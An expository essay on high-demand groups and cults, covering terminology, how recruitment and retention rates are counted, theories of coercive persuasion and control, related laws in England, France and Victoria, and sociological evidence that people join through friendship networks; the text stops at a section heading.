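# Cults, coercive control and recruitment through personal relationships

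## What high-demand groups are and how their recruitment is counted

A high-demand group asks its members for much of their time, money, obedience and private life. Some are religious communities whose members live together and work for the movement full-time. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, puts the Unification Church (the "Moonies", followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon) and the Hare Krishna movement among these. Others sell coaching, healing or business success. High-demand groups find most of their members through personal relationships, but most of the people they approach never join. Psychologists, sociologists, campaigners and former members have argued for about half a century over how to interpret this, partly because they use different terms and count different people.

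### The word "cult" and its replacements

Most scholars prefer the term *new religious movement*, a neutral name for a recently founded religious group, whether or not it makes high demands. These movements only partly overlap with high-demand groups. A meditation school whose clients pay for a course and then go home may be a new religious movement that asks very little of anyone, while a coaching business with no religious content can take over a client's savings and friendships.

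*Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (Pitchford, Bader and Stark, 2001) uses "cult" as a technical term for a religious organisation that deviates from the norms of its society and has novel beliefs and practices. A sect also deviates from those norms but has traditional beliefs, while a church supports them. The Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France under these definitions, which do not depend on harm, obedience or methods of recruitment.

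In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones, the leader of Peoples Temple, died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them by cyanide. Newspapers had until then treated the new religions separately, but afterwards, according to research that Barker cites, they tended to lump them together as "cults". Two months after the deaths, the researcher Albert Gollin asked residents of Washington, DC, for their opinion of a list of religious movements, one of which he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and over a quarter viewed it unfavourably. The campaigners who used the word "cult" most had not featured Peoples Temple in their literature before 1978.

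Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) argue in *The C Word* that the term "cult" is unfit for purpose at best and destructive at worst. CIFS, an Australian support organisation for former members and their families, partly disagrees. Its *CultWatcher Handbook 2026* (2026) uses "cult" alongside "high-control group" on the ground that the older word has a recognised meaning in clinical, legal and research settings. In the Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), a parliamentary committee opposes writing "cult" into law. The word has no agreed definition, and it draws attention to what a group believes rather than what it does.

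The term "high-demand group" avoids some of this, but it is broad enough to cover the Catholic Church and the US Marine Corps. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* gives both as examples of institutions that require strict discipline and obedience. The term describes how much a group demands of its members and does not imply wrongdoing.

Two further terms concern pressure, and writers often treat them as the same. *Coercive persuasion* means systematic social and psychological pressure said to change a person's beliefs and loyalty against their prior will; "thought reform" and "brainwashing" are older names for it. The definition needs the words "said to" because people dispute whether this happens in high-demand groups. Robbins argues in *Constructing cultist mind control* that such terms are never purely scientific, since people apply them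 only to influence they already disapprove of.

*Coercive control* means a continuing pattern of isolation, surveillance, rules and threats by which one party governs another's daily life. The term is familiar from domestic abuse law. The UK government's guidance, quoted in The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025), lists acts such as cutting a person off from support, exploiting their resources and regulating their everyday behaviour. But the British offence applies only where victim and perpetrator were "personally connected", as partners or relatives are, so it does not cover groups as such. The Family Survival Trust, which campaigns on the issue, wants a law that covers them. The Parliament of Victoria committee also wants one, but as a separate offence, because in a group many people enforce the rules, the perpetrators change, and some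 of them are victims themselves.

The difference between the two terms matters for the evidence. A woman who stopped believing years ago may stay in a group because her children are in it and its members would shun her if she left. She lives under coercive control even though nobody has changed what she believes.

### From first contact to departure

Ruth, an invented example, is nineteen and has just moved to a new city to study. A classmate belongs to a high-demand group and asks her for coffee without mentioning their membership.

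Ruth would not call this first contact recruitment, and neither did most of the people who described their experiences to the Parliament of Victoria committee. Some had met a stranger with a bogus survey, or someone asking for directions at a railway station. The committee concluded that the majority came in through family or another trusted relationship. The Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to the committee's anonymous questionnaire named a friend or family member, which is a narrower category.

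Over the next weeks, Ruth comes to spend most of her social time with the classmate and two of the classmate's friends. An emotional tie between a member and a possible recruit is called an *affective bond*. The next step is an introductory event, which for Ruth is a free evening discussion. Groups differ a good deal in how much they disclose at this point. One witness in Victoria had been attending a Bible class three evenings a week, for about three hours each time, without knowing which organisation ran it. The organisers had told the witness not to discuss the class with friends or family.

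Ruth likes the evening and accepts an invitation to a week-long workshop in the country. She hears more of the group's beliefs there, and nearly everyone around her already holds them. She joins a month later, moving into a shared house, quitting her part-time job and giving the group her weekends. Eighteen months later she quarrels with a house leader, renews contact with her sister and leaves.

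Some people skip the workshop, others attend events for years without joining, and it is often unclear whether joining happens with the form, the first donation or the move into the house. Children born into a group have no first contact, so they do not belong in any conversion figure, and the Victorian committee considers the word "recruitment" misleading for them.

### One group, several success rates

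Suppose Ruth's group approaches 1,000 people in a year. Of these, 100 attend an introductory event, 10 join, and 5 are still members two years after joining. The *conversion rate* is the share of a stated starting group who join. The *retention rate* is the share of joiners who are still members after a stated time.

| What somebody counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined, out of those who attended | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
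| People who joined, out of those approached | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
| Members after two years, out of those approached | 5 ÷ 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Members after two years, out of those who joined | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |

The first three lines all measure how well the group converts people, and the largest is twenty times the smallest. People can choose the figure that suits their purpose without lying. A leader encouraging tired recruiters will quote 10%, as will a campaigner who wants to alarm parents, while someone defending the group as harmless will quote 0.5%. A tenth of those approached attend, a tenth of those who attend join, and half of those who join stay, so the share of those approached who stay is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

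Whether Ruth counts as a success for the group depends on when the researcher stops counting. She left eighteen months after joining, so she is one of the ten but not one of the five. She would have counted as a success if the researcher had stopped after a year. Pitchford and colleagues argue that the success of a whole movement likewise depends on whether one asks after a decade, a century or a millennium, and that the choice is arbitrary.

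The choice of starting group is an even bigger problem. The 100 people who attended were curious, lonely or fond of the person who asked them, so they were not a random tenth of the 1,000 approached. The 10% of them who joined therefore can't be used to work out how many of the other 900 would have joined if they had attended. "Approached" also has no fixed meaning. It may mean being handed a leaflet or befriended for three months, and a recruiter who stops the same commuter on four mornings may record four approaches. Barker's much-quoted finding that 90% of guests at a Unification Church workshop did not join leaves out everyone who was approached but never came to the workshop.

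A simple headcount of current members also misleads, because it understates both how many people join a group and how many leave. The Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at once, on Barker's estimate, but 30,000 or more may have passed through it during the 1970s.

### Three sources of evidence

Researchers can watch a group from inside, survey the people who come to it, or ask those who have left. Each method misses somebody.

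Observation can reveal behaviour that a questionnaire would miss. While studying the Unification Church for a paper published in 1965, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark noticed two men of doubtful commitment grinning at each other during group prayers while everyone else kept their eyes shut. But Lofland and Stark relied entirely on narrative notes, and Stark later conceded, with Pitchford and colleagues, that they had far too little information about people who spent considerable time with the group but never joined, which is needed to explain why others did. Observers also hear members' stories of how they joined, which members tend to tell in line with doctrine, describing a search for truth and leaving out the roommate who invited them. Several movements, above all the Unification Church, also offered scholars hospitality by sponsoring academic conferences. Sociologists argued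 openly over whether to attend, and Barker was among those who defended going.

Surveys with a comparison group fix the worst of these gaps. Barker gave a questionnaire to 1,017 people as they arrived for their first Unification Church service, so she could compare those who later joined with those who did not. Of the three designs, this is much the best for studying who joins. Its weakness is again the starting group, which leaves out people who turned down an invitation. In her 1986 review, Barker complained that few researchers used comparison groups, and she singled out a study that attributed joining to nine motives, including a spiritual search, rebellion, idealism, a wish for attention and a dead-end job. Most young adults could recognise at least one of these motives in themselves, but most do not join such a group.

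Former members are indispensable sources on what visitors don't see, including abuse that leaders hide. But they are a selected group, and how they left affects what they report. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid for "deprogramming", in which hired men seized a member and held them until they renounced the faith. Barker reviewed the research and found that deprogrammed members condemned their old movement considerably more than people who had left on their own. Writers who believed in brainwashing relied heavily on the accounts of deprogrammed members. Former members' accounts also become more selective over time.

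The Victorian inquiry has a milder form of the same problem. It drew on 291 submissions and 317 questionnaire responses, all from people who chose to come forward, and 94.9% of those who answered the questionnaire reported psychological harm. Someone who lost interest and left after six months had little reason to respond, so this figure can't be applied to members in general. The opinion piece *Anti-Cultism Down Under* (Doherty, 2026) calls the committee's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. Self-selection makes it hard to estimate how common the harm is, but it gives much less reason to doubt that people experienced what they described.

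### The two disputes

One dispute is whether members are coerced or choose freely. Psychologists and psychiatrists have tended to see coercion and sociologists to see choice, with exceptions on both sides. Barker thought a method that failed with 90% of workshop guests and lost most of its converts within two years could hardly be mind control. The Parliament of Victoria committee holds that consent given under coercive conditions is not genuine consent. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Barker's argument rests on who joins and leaves, while the committee is mostly concerned with life inside the group. Someone could join freely and be unable to see a way out a year later.

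The other dispute is over what a low success rate means. Ruth's group failed with 990 people out of 1,000. It may have reached a *persuasion ceiling*, a limit on how many people a persuader can win over, or how far, regardless of skill or effort. Or it may have hit a *recruiter bottleneck*, where growth stopped because recruiters and leaders ran out of time and attention, however people might have responded to more of both. Or it may have been *screening* people, by choosing whom to pursue or setting demands that made unsuitable people drop out, in which case it never wanted some of the 990.

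A conversion rate of 1% is compatible with all of these. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the rate changes when recruiters spend more time with the same kind of person. That would also help show whether an AI system that could maintain thousands of friendships at once would recruit any better. The 900 people who never attended are poor evidence, because most of them may have talked to a stranger for only two minutes. The 90 who attended but did not join are better evidence, though some of them came for only one evening.

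## The view that members are held by coercive persuasion and control

On the coercive view, Ruth never got to decide whether to give up her job, her weekends and her sister. She would have refused if the group had asked for all of that at the start, but it made a series of small requests instead. By the time the requests grew large, she had lost the friends, information and free time she needed to think them over.

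The theory behind this view began with research on people who could not leave the "thought reform" programmes that the Chinese Communist Party ran in prisons and special colleges after 1949. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through these programmes, 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he used the interviews to identify eight features for judging any environment that people compare to brainwashing. According to Barker, psychologists and psychiatrists who later described cult members as victims generally followed the chapter that sets out these features.

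### Lifton's eight features

Lifton thought everything else depended on *milieu control*, the control of communication. It covers what people see, hear, read and write, and eventually what they let themselves think. In Ruth's shared house it might mean that housemates read her messages and go with her on visits home. Lifton thought such control was never complete. The Chinese authorities used it openly, and prisoners knew that others were informing on them, though not always who.

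In *mystical manipulation*, leaders arrange experiences that seem spontaneous. Ruth's classmate tells the house leader that Ruth is lonely, and the next day the leader tells Ruth he has sensed a sadness in her. Ruth takes this as proof of his insight. A member who stops trusting the leaders but sees no way out may adopt what Lifton calls "the psychology of the pawn". She learns to read the cues, goes along with them and helps to manipulate others, so she can still be a good recruiter despite her private doubts.

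The *demand for purity* divides the world into good and evil and sets a standard that nobody can meet, so members always feel guilty. If Ruth misses her sister, the group calls it selfishness. The *cult of confession* requires her to admit it at a weekly meeting. Lifton noticed that compulsory confession tends to become a performance and to multiply secrets. People confess small secrets to protect larger ones, such as their doubts about the movement.

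Lifton's *sacred science* is a doctrine that nobody may question and that claims scientific precision, so a critic seems both wicked and ignorant. *Loading the language* means replacing thought with stock phrases, for which Lifton coined the term "thought-terminating cliché". In China, any wish for individual expression was dismissed as "bourgeois mentality". Ruth's housemates might call every objection "negativity".

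*Doctrine over person* means that members reinterpret their own experience to fit the teaching. Ruth had a happy childhood, but the group teaches that ordinary families are loveless, and after some months she describes hers that way. The last feature, the *dispensing of existence*, is the group's claim to decide who has a right to exist. In revolutionary China this could mean execution. Ruth's group holds that outsiders' lives count for little and that anyone who leaves is spiritually dead.

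In a later edition of *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton himself extended the argument to cults, which he described as groups with a leader who becomes an object of worship, patterns of thought reform, and exploitation of ordinary members by those above them. But the features he listed are matters of degree. He accepted that every group has some loaded language, and he gave no threshold at which a strict monastery or a political party becomes totalist. Two careful observers could therefore apply his list to the same group and disagree.

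### Schein's sequence

The social psychologist Edgar Schein focused on what happens to a person over time rather than on the environment Lifton described. In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein and his colleagues studied American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons and described the process in three stages adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin.

*Unfreezing* destroys a person's confidence in how they see themselves. For example, the authorities accuse a missionary of spying. He insists that he is innocent, and his cellmates, who have already confessed, berate him day and night for lying. He sleeps little, hears nothing from home and begins to wonder whether he has done something wrong.

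In *changing*, he finds a new way to understand his past, usually by identifying with somebody who has already made the change. A friendlier cellmate points out that he once mentioned troop movements in a letter. The missionary had thought of this as gossip, but he comes to agree that it helped an enemy government and that he was therefore, in some sense, a spy.

*Refreezing* makes the new outlook stable. The cellmates praise the prisoner's confession, the guards treat him better, and he starts to help with the next prisoner who claims to be innocent. Schein thought a person's new beliefs lasted only if the people around him supported them, so he expected many of these changes to fade once the prisoners got home.

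Ruth's first months are easy to describe in these terms. The workshop convinces her that her old ambitions were shallow, she models herself on a housemate she admires, and she begins inviting other students to coffee. But Schein's prisoners faced this pressure because they were locked in, whereas Ruth could have walked to the railway station. Anyone who applies the theory to her has to explain what took the place of imprisonment, and later writers have given different answers.

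### What takes the place of the prison wall

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist at Berkeley, argued that cults hold recruits through deception and so don't need to lock them in. In her view, thought reform in cults works by keeping people unaware that anyone has a plan to change them, and by revealing the group's demands one at a time, so that each seems a small addition to the last. In the prisons Lifton studied, by contrast, the authorities openly announced that they meant to reform people.

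By 1979 Singer had interviewed nearly 300 current and former members of such groups. The psychologist Michael Langone, who worked with her, defends her against the charge of crude theorising. Langone (2005) quotes her as saying that groups were "far from uniform", and that their practices "constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning", whether or not anyone intended this. The Parliament of Victoria committee's findings are close to Singer's view. The committee describes recruitment as a gradual process in which groups conceal their full intentions until people trust them.

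Steven Hassan joined the Unification Church as a student in New York in 1974 and left after a deprogramming two years later. His "BITE model" sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group controls behaviour when it decides where Ruth sleeps and how long, and information when it forbids her to read critics. It controls thought when it teaches her to chant whenever she has a doubt, and emotion when it convinces her that people who leave get cancer. Hassan still relies on Lifton, and recommends the older list in *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*. His own model is easier to use as a checklist but has the same difficulty over thresholds, which he deals with by placing groups on a continuum from healthy to destructive influence.

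The sociologist Janja Lalich spent more than ten years in the Democratic Workers Party, a Marxist-Leninist group in California. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared it with Heaven's Gate, a group in which 39 members killed themselves in 1997. They believed that their bodies were only containers, that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft had come for them. Lalich argues that such people do choose, and may reason quite well, but only among the options that the group's beliefs and rules leave them. Staying behind would have been irrational for someone who accepted all of Heaven's Gate's premises.

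Lalich also uses Lifton's idea of "personal closure", which *Thought-Reform System* (Lalich, 2024) describes as a state in which people no longer have to struggle inwardly over what is true. This state is partly a relief, which helps to explain why members defend it. Lalich's account treats members as thinking more than any of the other accounts does.

Alexandra Stein, a social psychologist and another former member of a political cult, starts from attachment theory, which explains how children bond with their caregivers. A frightened child runs to its parent. If the parent is also the source of the fear, the child has no one else to turn to and shows a confused mixture of clinging and avoidance, which psychologists call disorganised attachment. In *Terror, Love and Brainwashing* (2017), Stein argues that these groups put adults in the same position. The house leader shouts at Ruth late at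 night for failing the group. She no longer speaks to her sister, so she goes to the leader for comfort. He forgives her, and her relief ties her to him more closely.

Stein's theory fairly clearly predicts that a member who keeps one trusted friend outside the group will be harder to hold. Ruth did leave soon after renewing contact with her sister. But somebody who had already decided to leave would also have reason to ring her sister, so stories like this are weak evidence until researchers know whether the decision or the contact came first.

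### Booneville and the early samples

The strongest example for the coercive view is a camp that Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church ran in Boonville, California, in the 1970s. Recruiters met young travellers in San Francisco, often near bus stations, and invited them to dinner with a friendly community. Guests then went to the camp for a weekend, and later for longer. Members kept them company nearly all day, filled the hours with lectures, singing and games, and showered them with affection, a practice known as "love bombing". Many guests did not learn until later that the community belonged to the church.

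The camp's staff used the deception that Singer described and controlled communication much as in Lifton's account. Langone says that Booneville fitted the brainwashing model far better than any other group, because its methods were systematic and relatively effective. He also reports that some English members of the Unification Church thought their American counterparts were "fanatics", so Booneville may have been unusual even within the church.

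It nevertheless shaped what a generation of parents and therapists thought a cult was. Langone compares two surveys of former members, one that Conway, Siegelman and Coggins published in 1986 and his own from 1992. In both, the researchers found respondents through contacts of contacts.

| | Conway and colleagues | Langone |
|---|---|---|
| Former members surveyed | 426 | about 300 |
| Groups they came from | 48 | 101 |
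| From the Unification Church | 44% | 5% |
| Deprogrammed | 70% | 13% |
| Average age at joining | 21 | 24.8 |
| Average years in the group | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Nearly half of the earlier sample came from one church, and many of the parents then organising against cults had children who had been through Booneville. Langone says he used to complain about the "Moonification" of the subject. He thinks his warnings about samples did less to change minds than the arrival of former members who had joined at an older age, came from many different groups and had mostly left without help.

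The newer sample weakens the coercive view as a theory of recruitment, since most of these people had never been anywhere like Booneville. It is weaker evidence against the claim that groups keep people from leaving once they have joined. Langone's respondents had stayed more than twice as long on average as those in the earlier sample, although part of that gap may exist because deprogrammers cut short so many of the earlier memberships.

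### From intimate partners to groups

Evan Stark, an American sociologist and social worker, also had to explain how people can be held without being locked in, in his work on domestic abuse. Police and courts looked for separate assaults, and if each was minor they treated the case as minor. In *Coercive Control* (2007), Stark argued that this missed the main harm. A man may seldom hit his partner and still decide what she wears, count her money, time her trips to the shops and drive off her friends. She is physically able to leave, but she knows he will punish her if she does. Stark compared her position to a hostage's and called the abuse a crime against liberty.

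England and Wales made coercive control a crime in the Serious Crime Act 2015. Prosecutors must show that the accused repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced someone they were personally connected to. The behaviour must have made the victim fear violence on at least two occasions, or caused serious alarm or distress that substantially affected daily life. Prosecutors must also show that the accused knew, or ought to have known, that it would have a serious effect. The maximum sentence is five years. A jury can convict without deciding whether anyone changed the victim's beliefs, so the offence avoids most of the argument over brainwashing. But it doesn't cover most cult leaders, because it requires a personal connection to the victim.

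French law does apply to groups. A 2001 law dealt with cults through the existing offence of abusing a person's ignorance or weakness (Lextenso, 2024). Prosecutors had to prove that somebody had fraudulently exploited the victim's condition. The French Parliament's *LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) made it a crime in itself to put or keep a person in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques liable to impair judgement. It must also seriously damage the person's health or lead them to do something seriously harmful to themselves.

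The basic penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the offender leads a group whose activities create or exploit subjection, and to seven years and €1 million if members of such a group commit the offence as an organised gang. The same law punishes people who pressure patients into abandoning necessary medical treatment. A patient's free and informed decision normally rules that offence out, but not if the patient was in a state of subjection.

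At first reading, a committee of the upper house, the Sénat, struck out the new crime, and left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale tried to do the same. Its supporters there said it filled a legal gap because it removed the need to prove fraudulent abuse.

Much of the French effort now concerns health. According to SeniorActu's *Dérives sectaires*, the government's agency on cultic abuses, Miviludes, received 4,571 reports and enquiries in 2024, and 37% of those it received between 2022 and 2024 were about health and well-being. The agency published a new guide on the subject in September 2026. These figures count reports and enquiries, not convictions, and many concern a single unqualified practitioner with a few patients.

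In Australia, a Parliament of Victoria committee recommended in July 2026 that the state make "group-based coercion" a crime by February 2029, after the Victorian Law Reform Commission reports on the options. The committee wants the commission to consider an offence that requires a sustained pattern of conduct and control pervasive enough to suppress a person's capacity "to live, think, or act independently of the group". Consent produced by the coercion would be no defence. The law would mainly punish those who build and profit from the system, and would make allowance for members who enforced it under duress. The committee also worried that extending family violence law to cover groups would dilute existing services for victims of family violence.

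Hassan (2026), in *Inside Australia's Landmark Cult Inquiry Report*, interviews two former members who gave evidence. One of them, Lara Kaput, calls the proposal the first of its type in the world, which overlooks France. She would have preferred an offence that focused on crime and left out the language about belief. The proposal is not yet law. The state government has six months to respond, according to Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), which takes it to the end of January 2027. The next election is on 28 November 2026 (Parliament of Victoria, *Get involved*), so a different government may have to respond. Japan has relied on civil law instead. In March 2025 a Tokyo court ordered the dissolution of the Unification Church as a religious corporation over its fundraising.

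Under both the French and Victorian texts, a court decides what pressure did to a person's mind. American psychologists and judges disputed this question in the 1980s.

### The professional and court disputes

The view that members could not choose for themselves threatened their liberty, because others could then claim the right to choose for them. American parents were then asking courts for custody of their adult children, and academics testified on both sides of these cases. Barker describes a Washington survey of January 1979 in which almost a third of respondents would have accepted forcing cult members to rejoin their families.

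In the mid-1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion, whose members included Langone. In May 1987 the APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology declined to endorse the task force's report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. Critics have cited this decision ever since as the profession's rejection of brainwashing. Singer's defenders point out that the board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. The board's memorandum partly supports both readings, because it rejected this particular report in harsh terms but left the underlying question open.

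The APA had also wavered in court. In early 1987 it told the California Supreme Court, in a joint brief, that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion, but it withdrew from the brief within weeks. The case had been brought by David Molko and Tracy Leal, two former members of the Unification Church. Two recruiters had approached Molko, a young law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop in 1979, and when he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. He went to Booneville, joined the church and gave it $6,000.

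The court ruled in 1988 that both could take their fraud claims to trial. It reasoned that judges may not decide whether a religion's beliefs are true, but can hold a church liable for lying about who it is. It also allowed them to argue that, by the time they learned the truth, the church's methods had left them unable to make a real choice. But it rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment, because the church had kept her there by threatening her family with damnation, which the constitution protects as religious speech. Victoria's law reform commission would have to consider this kind of pressure, because the committee's list of non-physical coercion includes "spiritual or existential threats".

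The theory did worse in *United States v. Fishman* in 1990. Steven Fishman, on trial for mail fraud, pleaded insanity and blamed the Church of Scientology's influence on him. A federal judge in California refused to let Singer or the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify that cults practise thought reform. Lifton and Schein had studied people under physical confinement, and the judge found that scientists did not generally accept extending their findings to groups that people could walk out of. Defenders of the theory reply that a ruling about what scientists accepted in 1990 cannot settle whether those scientists were right. That is fair, but the judge had identified the real gap in the argument, which Singer, Lalich and Stein tried to fill by explaining what holds members who are not physically confined.

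### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics also charge that no evidence could count against the theory, because its supporters can say that a happy member is under mind control, that the control wore off if she leaves, and that recruiters had too little time with a guest who never joins. Sociologists who argued this way were often criticizing an oversimplified version of the theory. Barker, for example, wrote that victims of mind control would be incapable of deciding for themselves to join. Langone accepts that some vocal laymen held this view, but complains that sociologists hardly ever quoted the professionals they were attacking, most of whom thought that the effect of a group's pressure depended on the person and the situation.

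Langone's complaint has merit, but a more flexible theory is also harder to test. Some defenders went further and defined mind control by the conditions a group creates, not by how many people succumb. That definition does not conflict with Barker's finding that 90% of workshop guests did not join, or with the fact that only 21 American prisoners refused to come home after the Korean War. But its defenders still have to show that the conditions have any effect.

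The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki offered the most useful answer. From 1997 he argued that his colleagues had in effect blacklisted the idea of brainwashing without testing it, and that both sides were wrong to look for it in recruitment. He thought it explains why some members later find it so hard to leave and has little to do with why they join, so low conversion rates are no objection to his version. On his account, intense confession and criticism, together with dependence on a charismatic leader, rebuild a member's sense of who she is, so that leaving feels like self-destruction. He called this an *exit cost*, meaning a psychological cost on top of any lost savings or friends.

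High departure rates might be evidence against this view. Most of the Unification Church converts whom Barker followed left within two years, which would be strange if the church had made leaving unbearable. Zablocki replied that groups put only some members through the full process, usually those they want to rely on most. That reply could explain away any departure unless researchers identify those members beforehand. Zablocki is wrong if those members then stay no longer than others who have just as much to lose.

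Fear of shunning is a rival explanation for why members stay. The Victorian committee found that shunning is often the most powerful means of psychological control in these groups, and that people may remain even when they recognise the harm. If a member stays only to avoid losing her children, her case is evidence of coercive control but weak evidence of coercive persuasion. Support for Zablocki's theory would have to come from members who have lost faith in the leader and could leave with little outward loss, but still cannot bring themselves to go.

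## The view that people join through friends and by choice

Sociologists who watched groups recruit generally reached a simpler explanation than coercion. People make friends with members, start to care what those friends think, and later take on their beliefs, much as someone might pick up the politics of a new workplace. This doesn't require breaking anyone's will. By the time Ruth's group asked her to join, nearly everyone she saw day to day belonged to it, and nobody whose opinion mattered to her had objected.

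Young Oon Kim, the missionary who brought Sun Myung Moon's teaching to the American West Coast, first tried to recruit strangers through public talks but won no converts that way, according to Everton (2013) in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* Her first three converts were close friends, and their husbands joined next.

### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, based a theory of conversion on Kim's group while it was still tiny. They observed it closely from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time they counted 21 converts, and they had full information on 15. They proposed that seven conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for conversion. Each successive condition leaves fewer people available. The converts' names below are pseudonyms from the paper.

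Three of the conditions concern the person before any contact with the group. The first is *tension*, a lasting and painful gap between the life someone wants and the life they have. Elmer thought of himself as an inventor and a man of learning, but he had dropped out of two colleges, could barely read, and was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle. Lofland and Stark admitted that many people have worse troubles. The second condition is that converts looked for *religious* answers to their problems. One former soldier kept moving between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, because he could not decide whether his problems were religious or psychiatric. The third is that converts had given up on conventional churches and become *seekers*. One man attended Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist church in the evening.

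The fourth condition is a *turning point*. Converts met the group when they had just moved, lost a job or left college, and so were free to do something different.

The fifth is an emotional bond with at least one member, which usually formed before belief. Lester, a graduate student, had already turned his life over to Kim when he told an observer that he still could not fully reconcile her doctrine with his intellect. New members also joined through existing friendships. Kim befriended Bertha, whose friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed her into the group. Alice's husband Merwin and his workmate Elmer joined after them. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

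Sixth, ties to outsiders had to be missing or neutralised. Some converts had no close friends nearby, and others didn't tell the people who would have objected. A German immigrant wrote to his mother about the group only months after he had made up his mind, and she disowned him. A newly married student had grown close to Lester and Kim, but his wife could not accept the group. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and stopped believing it only months later.

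These six conditions were enough to make someone profess belief. The seventh, *intensive interaction*, led a believer to work for the group. Several of Kim's first followers agreed with her for many months without giving up much, until she moved into Alice and Merwin's house and saw them every day.

In Everton's summary of the theory, people join when their ties to members exceed their ties to nonmembers. Ties must differ in strength, since one wife outweighed two new friends. Ties to nonmembers can also favor joining, because some converts had friends who were seekers themselves and encouraged them. This makes the theory easy to apply in hindsight, when a researcher who knows what somebody did can decide that the stronger tie must have led to it. A proper test has to measure ties before people decide. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter came close to such a test in his work on Unification Church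 workshops. He found that people who joined had fewer outside affiliations than those who considered joining but did not.

Friends can draw people into a group without deceiving or exhausting them. A friend who belongs to a group can explain it, makes it more believable, and is harder to refuse than a stranger, all of which are ordinary features of friendship. Lofland later went further and wrote of people who "go about converting themselves". Barker's finding that most workshop guests did not join also fits this view.

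### Half of the friends, one in a thousand strangers

The best-known numbers for this view come from the Mormon church, which keeps good records of its missionary work. It gave Stark and another sociologist, William Sims Bainbridge, the data for all its missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. In their 1980 analysis, they sorted contacts by how much a Mormon friend or relative had taken part. Everton reports these rates.

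| What the Mormon friend or relative did | Contacts that ended in someone joining |
|---|---|
| Nothing (missionaries went door to door) | 0.1% |
| Suggested the person, but missionaries did not say who had done so | 7% |
| Suggested the person, and missionaries said who had done so | 8% |
| Had the person meet the missionaries in the friend's or relative's home | close to 50% |

Stark and Bainbridge had one more category, between the last two, for friends who set up the appointment with the missionaries.

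Missionaries in *Called to Serve*, a profile of two young men on their mission, also give the lowest figure, one baptism per 1,000 door-to-door encounters. This lends it some support, though they may have been repeating a number they had heard. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members do most of the church's recruiting, by making friends with people and introducing them to other Mormons.

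The 500-fold difference in the table can overstate how much friendship increases the chance of joining, because Mormons don't invite their friends at random. Suppose a Mormon couple befriend 20 neighbours over several years. They invite the four who have asked about their church, two of them come, and one joins. The missionaries record a success rate of 50%, but only 5% of the neighbours the couple befriended have joined. That is still far higher than the success rate from going door to door, but the neighbours who became friends with the couple may also have been unusual.

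The two middle rows show how much this selection could matter. When missionaries didn't mention the friend's name, they still succeeded 70 times as often as at a stranger's door, and mentioning it added only one percentage point. So most of the improvement can't come from mentioning the name. Either members knew whom to suggest, or their friendship had made the person more receptive before the missionaries arrived.

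Some members certainly began persuading their friends before missionaries got involved. New Era's *Pioneer Proselyters* (1976), a church magazine article about missionaries in Utah, credits member referrals with the missionaries' greatest successes. It describes members giving a friend a copy of the Book of Mormon with a handwritten testimony inside the cover before sending the missionaries a referral card. If members in Washington did the same, much of the persuasion had already happened by the point where the records start.

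To isolate the effect of friendship, the church would have had to list the people members wanted to invite, then choose at random which ones missionaries would meet in a friend's home and which they would visit without the friend's help. The records can't show what would have happened if the people who turned missionaries away at the door had met them in a friend's home instead. The records are therefore weak evidence that a group with more recruiters, or more patient ones, could convert half of all people.

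### Groups that recruit friends and groups that recruit strangers

The same pattern appears well beyond the Mormons. *Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) compared earlier studies of very different organisations, including Catholic Pentecostals, the Hare Krishna movement and the March of Dimes, an American health charity. More than half the members of every group except Hare Krishna had joined through relatives or friends, and in several groups more than 90% had. Hare Krishna devotees had to cut their ties with outsiders, which left them few friends to invite, so they recruited strangers in public places.

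These percentages measure something different from the Mormon ones. They describe how members joined, so they do not show how often a friend's invitation works. If members invite 95 friends and 5 strangers, and all 100 are equally likely to say yes, about 95% of the recruits will be friends even though friendship made no difference to anyone's answer.

Recruitment through friends is also common outside high-demand groups. Everton cites a finding from the 1990s that about 85% of Presbyterian church members had joined their congregation because they already knew someone there. He compares this with Marc Sageman's study of what Sageman called the global Salafi jihad, in which 83% had joined through some kind of social tie. These findings help the sociologists' case by making joining a cult look like joining any other group. But a theory that applies equally well to joining a church and joining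 a terrorist movement explains little about what happens to people after they join.

### What later tests left standing

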